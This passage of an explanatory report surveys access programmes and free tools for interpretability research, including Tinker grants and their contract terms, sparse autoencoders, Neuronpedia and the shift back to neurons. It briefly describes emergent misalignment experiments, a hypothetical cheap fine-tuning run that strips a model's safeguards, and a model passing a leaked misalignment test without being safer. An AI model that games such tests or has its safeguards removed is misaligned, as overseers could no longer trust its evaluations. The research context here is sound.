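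However, they couldn't find the Texas features or replace them with California ones. Thinking Machines Lab's *TrainingClient* lists gradients among the results of a training call, though its examples show only the loss and other summary figures. It has no function for reading or changing activations. Researchers can write their own loss formula, but it receives only token probabilities, so they couldn't, for example, train a model to make deception easier for a probe to detect in its activations.

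They can get around this by downloading the trained weights and studying them on their own GPUs with NNsight or any other interpretability software. Thinking Machines Lab's *Manage Checkpoints* describes how to export the weights, either as a small adapter to use with the original model or merged into a complete new model.

The legal terms for downloads are less clear for the newest models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) defines downloadable weights as those of certain open models that existed on 10 January 2026, plus users' modifications of them. Read literally, that excludes Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in November. However, Tinker now offers that model, and the export instructions mention no such limit. The definition also excludes Thinking Machines Lab's own models unless the company agrees otherwise in writing. The company has since released the weights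 of two of them, Inkling and Inkling-Small, under a separate policy.

### What the trained weights are good for

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, using 336 adapters of rank 32. The model then gave misaligned answers 18.8% of the time. The paper compared the model's average activations on aligned and misaligned answers and found a direction that represented misalignment.

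They also trained a version with just nine adapters of rank 1, which are simple enough to interpret directly. At rank 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b, so the adapter's effect on an input x is αb(a·x). The adapter adds one fixed direction to the output, scaled by how well the input matches one pattern. Some of the nine produced bad behaviour only in contexts like the training data, and the rest produced it more generally.

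Other researchers have used similar methods to work out what a model learnt during fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares activations from before and after training. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) ran fine-tuned models on 200 neutral prompts, such as a request to describe a morning routine, and used the activations to predict which of five subjects each model had been trained on. The predictions were right 61% of the time for unseen datasets, compared with 20% for guessing. Accounting for differences between datasets gives a wide uncertainty range of 42% to 81%.

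The same study also measured the adapters' weights directly, which takes so little computing that a student could do it on a laptop. The matrices B and A can each be split into a part that only rotates and a small r-by-r part. Multiplying the two small parts gives a 32-by-32 matrix with the same non-zero singular values (the sizes of the separate changes that make up ΔW) as the full 8,192-by-8,192 ΔW.

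Anyone who wants activations still needs GPUs. One GPU is enough for an 8-billion-weight model, but the compressed Kimi K3.1 Pro needs eighteen. Those would cost $36 an hour at the price assumed earlier, and Tinker credits can't pay for them.

Tinker's models also don't match those that some other free tools support. It retired the Llama models in June 2026, including the two for which Goodfire released SAEs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Deprecations* advises users not to depend on any one model, which is difficult for a researcher halfway through studying one. Grantees should export their adapters early. Other people could then repeat the analysis with the original open weights, which remain available elsewhere, but they could not repeat the training run on Tinker.

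### The grants and what they buy

Thinking Machines Lab announced grants for teaching and research about a month after it launched Tinker. It offers instructors $250 in credits per student, enough for the whole course, and research projects $5,000 or more. The company accepts applications at any time and aims to reply within a week. In August 2026, it added grants of up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models.

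The credits pay for many training runs on small models. For example, a run with 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each uses 3 million tokens. At the November 2026 prices in Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing*, that run costs $1.32 on Qwen3-8B, about $17 on Inkling (975 billion weights) and $96 on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Award | Runs on Qwen3-8B | Runs on Inkling | Runs on Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
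| $250 | about 190 | about 15 | 2 |
| $5,000 | about 3,800 | about 300 | 52 |
| $50,000 | about 38,000 | about 3,000 | 520 |

These figures exclude the cost of generating text from the trained models. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers, costs much more because the model generates text throughout training. Even so, $5,000 is probably more than enough for most experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model.

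The teaching grants may therefore be the best of the three for newcomers. A student could repeat a small emergent misalignment experiment many times for $250, and only the instructor has to apply. The student would still need a GPU and some guidance to study the activations afterwards.

None of the three early awards the company publicised was for interpretability. They went to a Stanford class on personalised language models, a Carnegie Mellon class on reinforcement learning, and Grant Rotskoff's chemistry lab at Stanford. Both universities are already among the largest producers of AI safety research. According to VentureBeat's *Thinking Machines' first official product is here*, Rotskoff's lab had used Tinker before its public launch and had raised a model's accuracy at converting chemical names to formulas from 15% to 50%. The grant may have helped the lab do more with a tool it already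 used.

### Applying for a safety grant

Applicants for the 2026 safety grants had about a month to send a one-page summary, the CVs of everyone involved, and contact and organisational details. Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grants* lists four selection criteria:

- **Relevance:** whether the project addresses an important problem in model safety.
- **Feasibility:** whether the plan, resources and team are likely to succeed.
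- **Construct validity:** for projects that design tests, whether the tests measure what they are supposed to.
- **Simplicity and generality:** whether other people could easily reproduce the method and use it elsewhere.

Successful applicants get model access, support and regular check-ins for up to six months. The short proposal suits people who have never written a grant application, and applicants don't need a university post. But reviewers who judge feasibility partly from CVs will probably favour people with experience.

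Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* has no heading for interpretability. The closest topic is emergent misalignment, where the company wants to know when narrow training changes a model's wider behaviour and through which mechanisms. Other suggestions include safeguards that survive further fine-tuning and estimates of the worst harm someone could do with a released model. The list is open-ended, so a good proposal on model internals could still win a grant.

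Applications closed on 25 September, and the company planned to review them within a week. It does not appear to have named any recipients, so it is too early to say whether any of them study model internals or are new to the subject.

### What the contract means for a doctoral student

Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) is the default contract for these grants. It would normally apply, for example, to a doctoral student at a poorly funded university who won $50,000 to study how bad medical advice changes Qwen3-8B.

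Under clause 2.1, the student receives credits that expire after twelve months and may use them only for the proposed project. The credits can't cover living expenses or a GPU for reading activations. Thinking Machines Lab sometimes pays cash. Its *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026) offered $100,000 in cash plus $25,000 in credits for work on how people and AI systems communicate in real time.

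Clause 2.2 makes the student responsible for any tax on the award. The student would have to pay it from other funds, because the service terms don't allow users to sell or transfer credits.

Under clause 2.3, the company pays no indirect costs. If the university charged 40% for overhead, the grant wouldn't cover the resulting $20,000. The student would have to persuade the university to waive the charge, find the money elsewhere or turn down the grant. Many universities may agree to a waiver because the student is getting credits rather than cash, but arranging it would delay the student's start.

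The student also has to decide whether to apply as an individual or on behalf of a university. Anyone who applies for a university promises that they have the authority to commit it to the contract, which a doctoral student normally doesn't. Applying as an individual avoids this problem, but under clause 5.2 the student must then cover the company's costs, including legal fees, if someone sues it over the student's research. A lawsuit over a paper on Qwen3-8B is unlikely, but a student could not afford to lose one. The company limits its own liability to $100.

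A university can sign a separate agreement that overrides these terms, but a poorly funded one may have nobody to negotiate it. The standard terms could therefore be hardest on the researchers who most need free access.

Under clause 3, the student owns the results but must release any published work under an open licence, either Creative Commons Attribution, which lets anyone reuse the work with credit, or another that the company approves. This should help other newcomers, who can read the paper and adapt its data for free. The student may have to avoid journals that don't allow such a licence, or pay a fee.

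The student also gives the company a permanent, irrevocable licence to use the work for any legal purpose, including training its models. The public can already reuse anything the student publishes under the open licence, so the company's extra rights matter most for unpublished material. For example, if the student built a private set of questions for detecting misalignment, the company could train on them, and its models might then pass the test without being any safer. However, in its ordinary service terms, the company promises not to train on data customers upload. A dataset made for a grant project and uploaded to Tinker seems to fall under both sets of terms, and it is unclear which would take priority.

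### Approval before publication

Grantees need written approval from Thinking Machines before they publish anything that mentions the company or that uses or is based on its materials. "Materials" includes components of its services, so the rule probably covers almost any paper about a model trained on Tinker. A paper that thanks the company for the grant needs approval because it mentions the company.

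The contract sets no time limit for the company's decision and no limits on its reasons for refusing. A slow reply could make the doctoral student miss a conference or submit a thesis late. The student could reduce the risk by asking for approval well before the submission deadline, or by getting a time limit in writing before accepting the grant.

The clause matters more if the results embarrass the company. Suppose a grantee finds that a single $17 training run removes Inkling's safeguards. The company has asked researchers to look for this kind of weakness, and it may well welcome the paper. But if it refused approval, the grantee would breach the contract by publishing. Removing the company's name wouldn't help if the experiment relied on Tinker. Any dispute would go to confidential arbitration, so the public might never hear about it.

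The company couldn't hide the weakness permanently, because Inkling's weights are public. Researchers without a grant could find the same problem on their own machines and publish it without the company's approval. But they would need far more hardware than the grantee did, and they might not know where to look. Researchers who expect the company to refuse approval may also choose a safer question, which would be very hard to measure.

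The ordinary service terms add to the uncertainty. They ban use of Tinker for benchmarking the service or "otherwise to our detriment or disadvantage". They also ban reverse-engineering any part of the service, including the company's own models, and researchers often describe interpretability as reverse-engineering a neural network. But Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) takes priority for the models whose weights the company has released, and it would be odd for the company to fund safety tests and then punish the researchers who run them. A grantee who plans to remove a model's safeguards should still get written permission first.

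Most of these terms have ordinary commercial reasons. An expiry date stops unused credits from building up into a debt the company may have to honour years later. A broad licence protects it from lawsuits if its staff are already working on a similar idea. Reviewing papers lets it remove confidential information, fix a security flaw before attackers read about it, and prevent authors from implying that it endorses their conclusions. The company also doesn't seem to have written the contract with awkward safety findings in mind, since Thinking Machines Lab's *Interactivity Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) opens with almost identical wording.

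For these purposes, a thirty-day review would protect the company almost as well as an unlimited right to refuse publication. During the review, the company could ask researchers only to remove confidential information, correct claims of endorsement, or wait while it fixed a security flaw.

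## Interpretability tools released free to everyone

Many of the best tools for studying model internals are free online, so researchers don't need a grant to use them. Users don't have to apply, and their access doesn't expire. Unlike Thinking Machines' safety grantees, they also don't need a sponsor's approval to publish. The tools include code libraries for reading and changing activations, collections of trained SAEs, and Neuronpedia, a website where visitors can explore a model's features without writing code.

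### Code libraries

TransformerLens is a free Python library that loads an open-weight model and lets researchers save, edit, remove or replace any of its activations while it runs. A researcher could use it for the whole Dallas patching experiment. NNsight is similar but can also run the experiment on NDIF's machines, whereas TransformerLens users have to find their own.

Neel Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, created TransformerLens after working at Anthropic. He modelled its main features on Garçon, Anthropic's internal research tool, according to the project description on Ecosyste.ms. This gave people outside Anthropic a version of a tool that only its staff had been able to use.

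The hardest part of running the library has been keeping up with new models. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) explains that earlier versions contained a rewritten copy of every type of model, so an experiment written for one model worked on all the others. But someone had to rewrite each new design by hand, and any mistake made the copy differ from the real model. Requests for missing models piled up. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, runs the original code from Hugging Face and adds an "adapter" that gives the model's parts standard names. It supports 48 model designs and about 9,000 models. Larson is also building a tool that uses Claude to draft new adapters.

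At its release, the new loading system couldn't split a model across several GPUs, but Larson expected to add this within about three months. Previous versions adjusted a model's weights by default to make them easier to analyse. The new system does this only if the user switches on a compatibility mode. The change shouldn't affect the model's answers, but it may affect its activations, which could confuse beginners who repeat older experiments.

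### Ready-trained SAEs

An SAE turns a list of activations, x, into a much longer list of features, f, and then rebuilds the activations from those features:

f = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = Df + d

The function σ sets weak features to zero. Training adjusts E, e, D and d so that the rebuilt list x̂ stays close to x while only a few features are active at a time. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends SAEs with about 262,000 features for most users, with 30 to 60 features typically active at once.

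Google DeepMind released the first Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, in 2024. Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 and covers every layer of every Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion weights, in both basic and chat versions. Making it required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion weights, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). That is over 3,000 times as much data as Goodfire collected from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, and far more than an ordinary access grant could pay for.

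Using the results takes much less computing power. The largest Gemma 3 model takes up 54 GB at two bytes per weight, so it fits on one 80 GB GPU, and the 1-billion-weight model runs on a laptop. Llama 3.3 70B, the larger of the two models that Goodfire's SAEs cover, needs at least two such GPUs. Neither company's free SAEs help with a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

People who download an SAE also inherit its makers' choices, including what text to train it on. Goodfire, for example, tried several datasets when it trained an SAE on an earlier Llama model, and found that a collection of chatbot conversations gave the most useful features for chat. An SAE trained on different text might have suited another project better.

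Google DeepMind lists research that the first Gemma Scope made possible, including work on why models hallucinate, how to extract secret knowledge from a model, and how to train safer models. The company doesn't say how many researchers have used it or how many of them were new to the field.

### Neuronpedia and circuit tracing

Someone without a GPU can start with Neuronpedia. For each feature, the site shows the passages that activate it most strongly and the tokens it makes more likely. Visitors can test the feature on their own text, or strengthen it and see how the model's answer changes. In October 2026, Neuronpedia listed 40 models, up from 11 when its founder made the site's code and data public in March 2025. Nearly all of the 40 have 32 billion weights or fewer.

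In June 2025, Neuronpedia added Circuit Tracer, a free tool from two researchers on Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hanna and Piotrowski. It brings to open-weight models the method that Lindsey and colleagues used to study the Dallas prompt inside Claude. The method depends on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate a calculation instead of rebuilding a list of activations. A transcoder takes what goes into part of a layer and predicts what comes out, using only a few features. Gemma Scope 2 includes transcoders for every layer. An experiment works like this:

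1. The researcher enters a prompt, and the tool records which transcoder features are active.
2. The tool calculates how much each feature contributed to later features and to the model's answer.
3. It removes the weakest links and draws the rest as a graph.
4. The researcher labels groups of features, such as "Texas", and steers them to check that they have the expected effect.

Neuronpedia's example is a graph of Gemma 2 2B's response to the Dallas prompt, so a student can try a version of Anthropic's experiment in a web browser. The result would apply only to Gemma, because Claude may answer the question differently. The graph could also be wrong wherever the transcoders approximate the model poorly, which makes the last step especially important.

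Tracing larger models takes a lot of compute. Google DeepMind suggests that researchers may want to reduce this by using transcoders with 16,000 features instead of 262,000, though these give a less detailed picture.

### Who pays and who maintains the tools

Google DeepMind and Goodfire paid for their own SAEs, while Neuronpedia depends on donors. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, founded Neuronpedia in 2023, and the Long Term Future Fund gave it a year's funding when it began to focus on SAEs. Its supporters now also include Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. The team had to raise money separately for the computing needed to produce the site's feature pages, according to its funding request on Manifund. As of January 2025, Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) included no plans to make money from the site. Larson thanks many contributors to TransformerLens but doesn't name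 a funder.

All this work depends on very few people. Larson became the main maintainer of TransformerLens in February 2026 because the previous one needed to step back. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports that the site could work with only a limited number of researchers because its engineering team was small. Lin hoped that opening the code would let researchers add features themselves, but the team had to pause most new features for two months to prepare the code. Lin also warned that the documentation might not be good enough for others to use.

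Users can't expect much individual help from such small teams. Larson invites users to book a call, and DeepMind provides a tutorial, but nobody is responsible for telling a beginner that an experiment doesn't make sense. Free tools may therefore be most useful to newcomers who can teach themselves or already have a supervisor.

It is hard to tell how many people use these free tools, because there don't seem to be up-to-date public counts of users, downloads or papers for any of them. On GitHub, a website where developers share code, SourcePulse counted 2,593 bookmarks for TransformerLens, and Ecosyste.ms recorded 794 for Neuronpedia in April 2026. Bookmarks show some interest, but many people bookmark software they never use, and others use it without bookmarking it. Grant programmes can ask applicants what they have published before, while free downloads leave no such record, though they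 may reach far more newcomers.

### Doubts about SAEs

SAEs were the favoured method when DeepMind released the first Gemma Scope. They were meant to separate seemingly unrelated concepts that share a neuron, which make individual neurons hard to study. For example, one neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a model has more concepts than neurons, so it uses the same neuron for several concepts.

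By 2025, many researchers were disappointed. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams found different features in the same model. A feature labelled "God" might also respond to text that was only vaguely religious or had no obvious connection to religion. Simpler methods generally worked better than features for practical jobs such as lie detection.

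In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their DeepMind team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Less than three weeks later, the same team released Gemma Scope 2 and acknowledged that it had made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. A tool can still be useful to others after its makers have moved on, but outsiders got DeepMind's best SAEs just as DeepMind was losing interest in improving them.

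Not everyone has given up on SAEs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) called them "a valuable tool" and presented a new version. Neuronpedia also lists recent SAEs for Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5.

### The return to neurons

Some researchers now think the field abandoned neurons too soon. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's own neurons can be as sparse as SAE features, and used them to trace circuits.

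In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the famous cat-and-car neuron actually detects V-shapes, which cat faces and car fronts share. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model.

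Those two figures are a poor measure of progress because they don't compare like with like, as thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*. A fairer comparison comes from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, which reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. That is still a large improvement, though some of it may come from a looser definition of "one meaning". Nanda raised this objection and called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He also worries that neurons with harmless individual meanings could combine to do something dangerous.

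In a later Goodfire paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neurons more directly. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert sub-networks of a 35-billion-weight Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron tested. Using the description, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which is usually easy to rule out.

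In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons do to a model's output, as well as what activates them. They describe a neuron that adds the name "John" for two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about who wrote a Gospel and the other about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This weakens one of the main reasons for preferring SAEs, though it doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, which measures something different.

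*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found in practical tests that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons were better than a keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

If neurons work well enough in place of SAE features, newcomers could skip training an SAE, one of the most expensive parts of the work, because neurons come with the model. They would still need GPUs to run the model and descriptions of what its neurons do. Goodfire has put an atlas of neurons online, which may help people who study the same model.

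### Which tools last

This change should have little effect on the code libraries, because they can read and alter neurons as well as any other activations. A small project called *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, for example, used TransformerLens to steer individual neurons in Gemma 2 2B without an SAE. Pretrained SAEs are more vulnerable, because they lose much of their value if researchers switch to another method or stop using the model the SAEs were made for. An SAE made for Gemma 3 can't simply be moved to Gemma 4.

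Neuronpedia has lasted by changing with the field. Lin recalls that it began as a guide to the neurons of GPT-2 small, with an online game in which players wrote explanations of what each neuron did. Players wrote more than 10,000 explanations, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin closed the game in early 2024 to concentrate on SAEs. The site now hosts many other methods, along with a Stanford project in which simple techniques worked better than SAEs for steering. Each change takes engineering work, so donors have to keep funding the site after it is built.

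Newer methods may also need more hardware. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained versions of their natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. Each contains two language models that start as copies of the model being studied. To read the activations of a 27-billion-weight model, a researcher needs the original and one of the copies, which together take 108 GB at two bytes per weight. A student who could run Gemma Scope 2 on a single 80 GB GPU would have to compress the models, load them one after the other or find a second GPU.

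Companies' priorities will affect which free tools come next. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team was focusing less on fully explaining how models work and more on research that could improve safety within about 18 months. This includes detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't state and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Some of the resulting tools may be useful to outsiders, but the team's most urgent problems concern Claude, whose internals outsiders can't study.

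Researchers who still want to explain whole models may therefore get less help from Anthropic and DeepMind than they did in 2024 and 2025, and more from Goodfire, where Cammarata is taking the opposite approach. He thinks it may be easier to understand an entire network than to find only the parts that matter for safety, because explaining each neuron helps researchers work out what its neighbours do.

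## How the programmes differ and what their sponsors gain

The programmes described so far range from free downloads that users can keep permanently to grants of up to $1 million. The table below compares what they give and who is eligible. It also includes ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, OpenAI's free subscriptions for scientists, the largest example of a company giving its product to academics.

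| Programme | What it gives | For how long | Who can apply | How the sponsor chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDIF | Shared use of large open-weight models | No set limit, but its grant ends in April 2028 | Researchers and students with a US affiliation or collaborator | Open registration |
| Schmidt Sciences interpretability call | $300,000 to $1 million | One to three years | Universities, national laboratories and nonprofits worldwide | Staff and outside reviewers |
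| CAIS cluster | GPU time | Usually four or eight months | Schmidt safety grantees, under the 2025 rules | Staff approval |
| NAIRR Start-Up | Time on one system | Up to three months | Researchers at US institutions | Short form |
| NAIRR full request | Supercomputer time | One year | Researchers at US institutions | Reviewers and a committee |
| Silico grants | Use of a $1,000-a-month service | Not announced | Mainly safety and life-science researchers | Not announced |
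| Tinker teaching grants | $250 in credits per student | One course | Instructors | Company review |
| Tinker research grants | $5,000 or more in credits | Unclear | Researchers and open-source developers | Company review |
| Tinker safety grants | Up to $50,000 in credits | Twelve months | Adults, with or without an institution | Company review of a proposal and CVs |
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in text-only API credits | Twelve months | Academic and nonprofit researchers in supported countries | Review every three months |
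| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | A subscription worth about $2,400 | One year | Researchers at selected universities | Checks on affiliation and research |
| Free tools | Software, trained SAEs and Neuronpedia | No limit | Anyone | No selection |

The terms also differ once a researcher has access:

| Programme | Indirect costs | Conditions on results | When support ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDIF | No cash involved | NDIF asks researchers to report papers | Code still works, but needs other GPUs |
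| Schmidt Sciences | At most 10% | Interim and final reports | Pay and computing stop |
| CAIS cluster | No cash involved | Past output counts towards more time | Team reapplies or moves to other machines |
| NAIRR | No cash involved | NAIRR publishes each project's title and abstract | Team reapplies or moves to other machines |
| Silico grants | Not announced | Not announced | Researcher keeps code and data but loses the agents |
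| Tinker safety grants | Sponsor pays none | Written approval before most publications | Exported adapters still work, and unused credits lapse |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | No cash involved | Unclear | Researcher pays or stops using it |
| Free tools | No cash involved | No approval needed | Downloads remain |

It is unclear whether the smaller Tinker grants carry the same terms as the safety grants.

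### Design choices that affect newcomers

Open registration avoids favouring people with a track record, but it works only when an extra user costs the sponsor very little. NDIF can offer it because its users share one copy of each model. A sponsor that gives out $1 million at a time has to choose between applicants, and will usually want evidence that the team can do the work. Schmidt Sciences, in its separate call on trustworthy AI, prefers joint proposals from several lead researchers and laboratories. That could help a newcomer who finds an established partner, but it puts anyone without contacts at a disadvantage.

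Some programmes give more weight to an applicant's institution than to their experience. ChatGPT for Academic Researchers accepts only universities and colleges with a high level of research activity, so a lecturer at a small teaching college can't apply. Under Anthropic's similar offer for scientists, a principal investigator (the head of a research group) has to sign up before anyone else in the group can join. Company credits also reach researchers through universities that are already strong. In 2026, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI ran a competition for up to $100,000 in Google Cloud credits, according to its *Google Cloud Credit Grants*. That year, Google's cloud was among the donated services "on pause" at NAIRR, which serves universities across the country.

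Researchers can also be ineligible because of where they live. Researchers outside the US can use NDIF's machines through a US collaborator, which again favours those who already know someone. The Thinking Machines Lab safety grants exclude people in countries under a US embargo and government employees who don't work for an accredited academic institution. When Anthropic launched its AI for Science grants, worth up to $20,000 a month in API credits, it excluded applicants from countries including China, Russia and Iran, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program*. China produces a substantial share of AI safety research, so excluding applicants from there could rule out many potential interpretability researchers.

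Several sponsors offer training or support from staff, but mostly for their own tools. OpenAI provides training for different levels of experience and access to specialists who know how researchers work. This may help a biologist use ChatGPT well, but it won't teach them how to design a patching experiment. NDIF's workshops and Goodfire's fellowship come much closer to teaching that kind of skill. But Goodfire required its fellows to work full time in its San Francisco office, which would be hard for a doctoral student elsewhere.

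Most of the support is also short compared with a doctorate, which often takes five years or more in the United States. A NAIRR Start-Up award lasts at most three months, and a year of credits covers a fifth of a five-year doctorate. Even NDIF's current grant ends a third of the way through a five-year doctorate started in September 2026.

A year may still be enough for a first paper. The median project in Hao and colleagues' survey took 123 days, though a beginner would need extra time to learn the methods. Short awards are therefore a reasonable way to let people try interpretability, but they give a student little reason to plan a thesis around a large model. NAIRR partly solves this by letting people move from a small trial to a full request. A sponsor could go further by promising successful beginners a second year.

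### ChatGPT for Academic Researchers

In July 2026, OpenAI announced free access to its best models for 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers. It planned to start with 10,000 that summer and reach the full number during 2027. Researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the École normale supérieure in France were among the first to get access.

Each participant in OpenAI's programme gets a year of service roughly equivalent to a $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro account, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). An approved researcher can invite up to four collaborators from the same institution, who count towards the 100,000 places. If every approved researcher invited four, the programme would reach only 20,000 research groups.

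At the normal subscription price, 100,000 accounts would cost $240 million for a year, more than 26 times NSF's grant to NDIF. OpenAI has promised "more than $250 million" for outside science through 2027, but that total covers the subscriptions, OpenAI's work with US national laboratories, and $50 million for a university initiative called NextGenAI. OpenAI is therefore probably counting the subscriptions at less than their normal price, unless it plans to spend well over $250 million. Running the models could cost much less than $240 million, since many people use only part of a subscription.

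The programme offers little to people who study AI itself. Axios points out that it doesn't give AI researchers the access to models' weights and training data that is their central request. OpenAI and Anthropic argue that withholding the weights helps prevent misuse. The subscription includes OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which could help with experiments on open-weight models.

Anthropic made a similar but smaller offer in August, with 10,000 seats for scientists. Its *Claude Team plan for scientists* gives verified research groups free standard seats, which normally cost $20 a month, and premium seats for $15 a month. The offer lasts twelve months.

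### What sponsors get in return

Thinking Machines' terms allow it to use the names of its safety grantees in marketing without telling them, and give it ownership of any feedback they provide about Tinker. The credits may also cost the company less than their face value, because it sets the price of its own service.

Sponsors can also recruit people. Goodfire told applicants that exceptional fellows could move into permanent research jobs. A newcomer who took such a job would stay in interpretability, but would increase the company's share of the field's researchers.

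Philanthropic funders can have commercial connections too. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, invested in Goodfire as part of a $150 million funding round that valued the company at $1.25 billion. If Schmidt Sciences' grants make interpretability more useful, his investment may become more valuable. But the call for proposals doesn't favour Goodfire's tools, and there is no sign that the investment affects which projects get money.

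OpenAI could benefit much more. Engadget's *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers* suggests that the programme could lead to more breakthroughs involving GPT models, and that scientists' dependence on the models could later bring in revenue from for-profit research. OpenAI also wants feedback on where its models fall short, and says it won't train on participants' data by default.

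These benefits underlie a broader argument that company grants can steer a field. In this argument, researchers get used to the free tools, so they become customers and cite the sponsor's products favourably. Their results also come to depend on a service the sponsor can withdraw. Eventually, the sponsor has a lot of influence over what people study and what they are willing to say.

Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla made a well-known version of this argument in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), which compared large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. But a few thousand dollars in credits may affect a researcher much less than company funding for their whole laboratory. Nobody seems to have measured whether access grants change the questions that interpretability researchers ask, so each step of the argument has to be judged separately.

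### Do free tools form habits?

Teaching grants are the most obvious way to form habits, because students often keep using the first tool they learn. Duke University's *New Grant Funds Hands-On Experience with Large Language Models at Duke* describes a natural language processing course whose students use Tinker through a teaching grant. Some may never have fine-tuned a model any other way.

These habits may be fairly easy to break. Tinker users write their own training programs in Python, and a coding agent could probably adapt one to different software in an afternoon. Interpretability researchers have also been quick to change methods, as they were when SAEs disappointed them.

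Many scientists were also using ChatGPT before OpenAI offered them free accounts. According to OpenAI, about 1.3 million people a week already used it for advanced science and mathematics, so even 100,000 new users would add less than 8%. Srugim's *OpenAI מחלקת מנוי חינם לעשרות אלפים* reports that preprints mentioning ChatGPT rose from 14 in February 2026 to 100 in three weeks of July. Those numbers are far too low to include every paper that mentions ChatGPT, and probably refer to mathematics papers that acknowledge its help, which OpenAI says are becoming more common. The rise came before OpenAI announced the programme, so free accounts can explain very little of it.

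OpenAI's figures show that heavy users turn to AI for large tasks more often. Among the top 20% of users in each field, nearly 7% of requests were for work that would take a person at least four hours, compared with 3.5% among other researchers. Frequent use may have made them more dependent on AI, or they may use it more because AI suits their work.

### Do habits bring customers and friendly papers?

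Interpretability researchers at universities are not an especially promising market, because a lab that needs a grant to use Silico may be unable to pay $12,000 a year for it afterwards. The company may gain more when a student takes a job in industry and recommends the software there. No sponsor appears to have published figures on how often this happens, which would require tracking what grantees and their later employers buy.

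Competition also limits how much a sponsor can profit from users' habits. A scientist whose free year of ChatGPT runs out could try Claude if Anthropic still has seats. That option helps much less if both companies stop offering free access.

Grants probably lead to more citations, because researchers normally name the tools they use. But a citation may not be favourable. A paper showing that a cheap Tinker run removes a model's safeguards would also cite Tinker. Public services have reasons to want citations too. NDIF, for example, uses its count of papers to show its value.

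A sponsor has more influence over what researchers say if it can block publication, as Thinking Machines can under its safety contract. *Ringen um KI-Sicherheit* (Soni, Rooprai and Noack, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also sought considerable control at first over what outside safety evaluators could publish, because they worried about trade secrets.

Anthropic has since given more freedom to some evaluators than to others. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, get company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can ask METR to remove narrowly defined information from its reports, but METR can challenge those requests in public, and Anthropic can't veto its findings. Evaluators with the most limited access, such as SecureBio, need permission to publish.

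METR and SecureBio are evaluators rather than grantees, but the difference between them also matters for grants. An organisation with METR's reputation can probably negotiate better terms than a doctoral student who needs $50,000 in credits. Newcomers may therefore be the least able to publish results that a sponsor dislikes.

### How sponsors influence the choice of topic

Sponsors can influence research simply by choosing which topics to fund. Schmidt Sciences limits its interpretability call to deceptive behaviour, while Thinking Machines Lab leaves its list of safety topics open.

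Thinking Machines, however, has a more direct commercial interest in the answers. It releases open-weight models and sells a service for fine-tuning them, and several of its suggested topics concern how to make such models safer to release. A safeguard that survived fine-tuning would benefit the public and remove one of the main objections to the company's business. But the company has asked for research that could hurt it, too.

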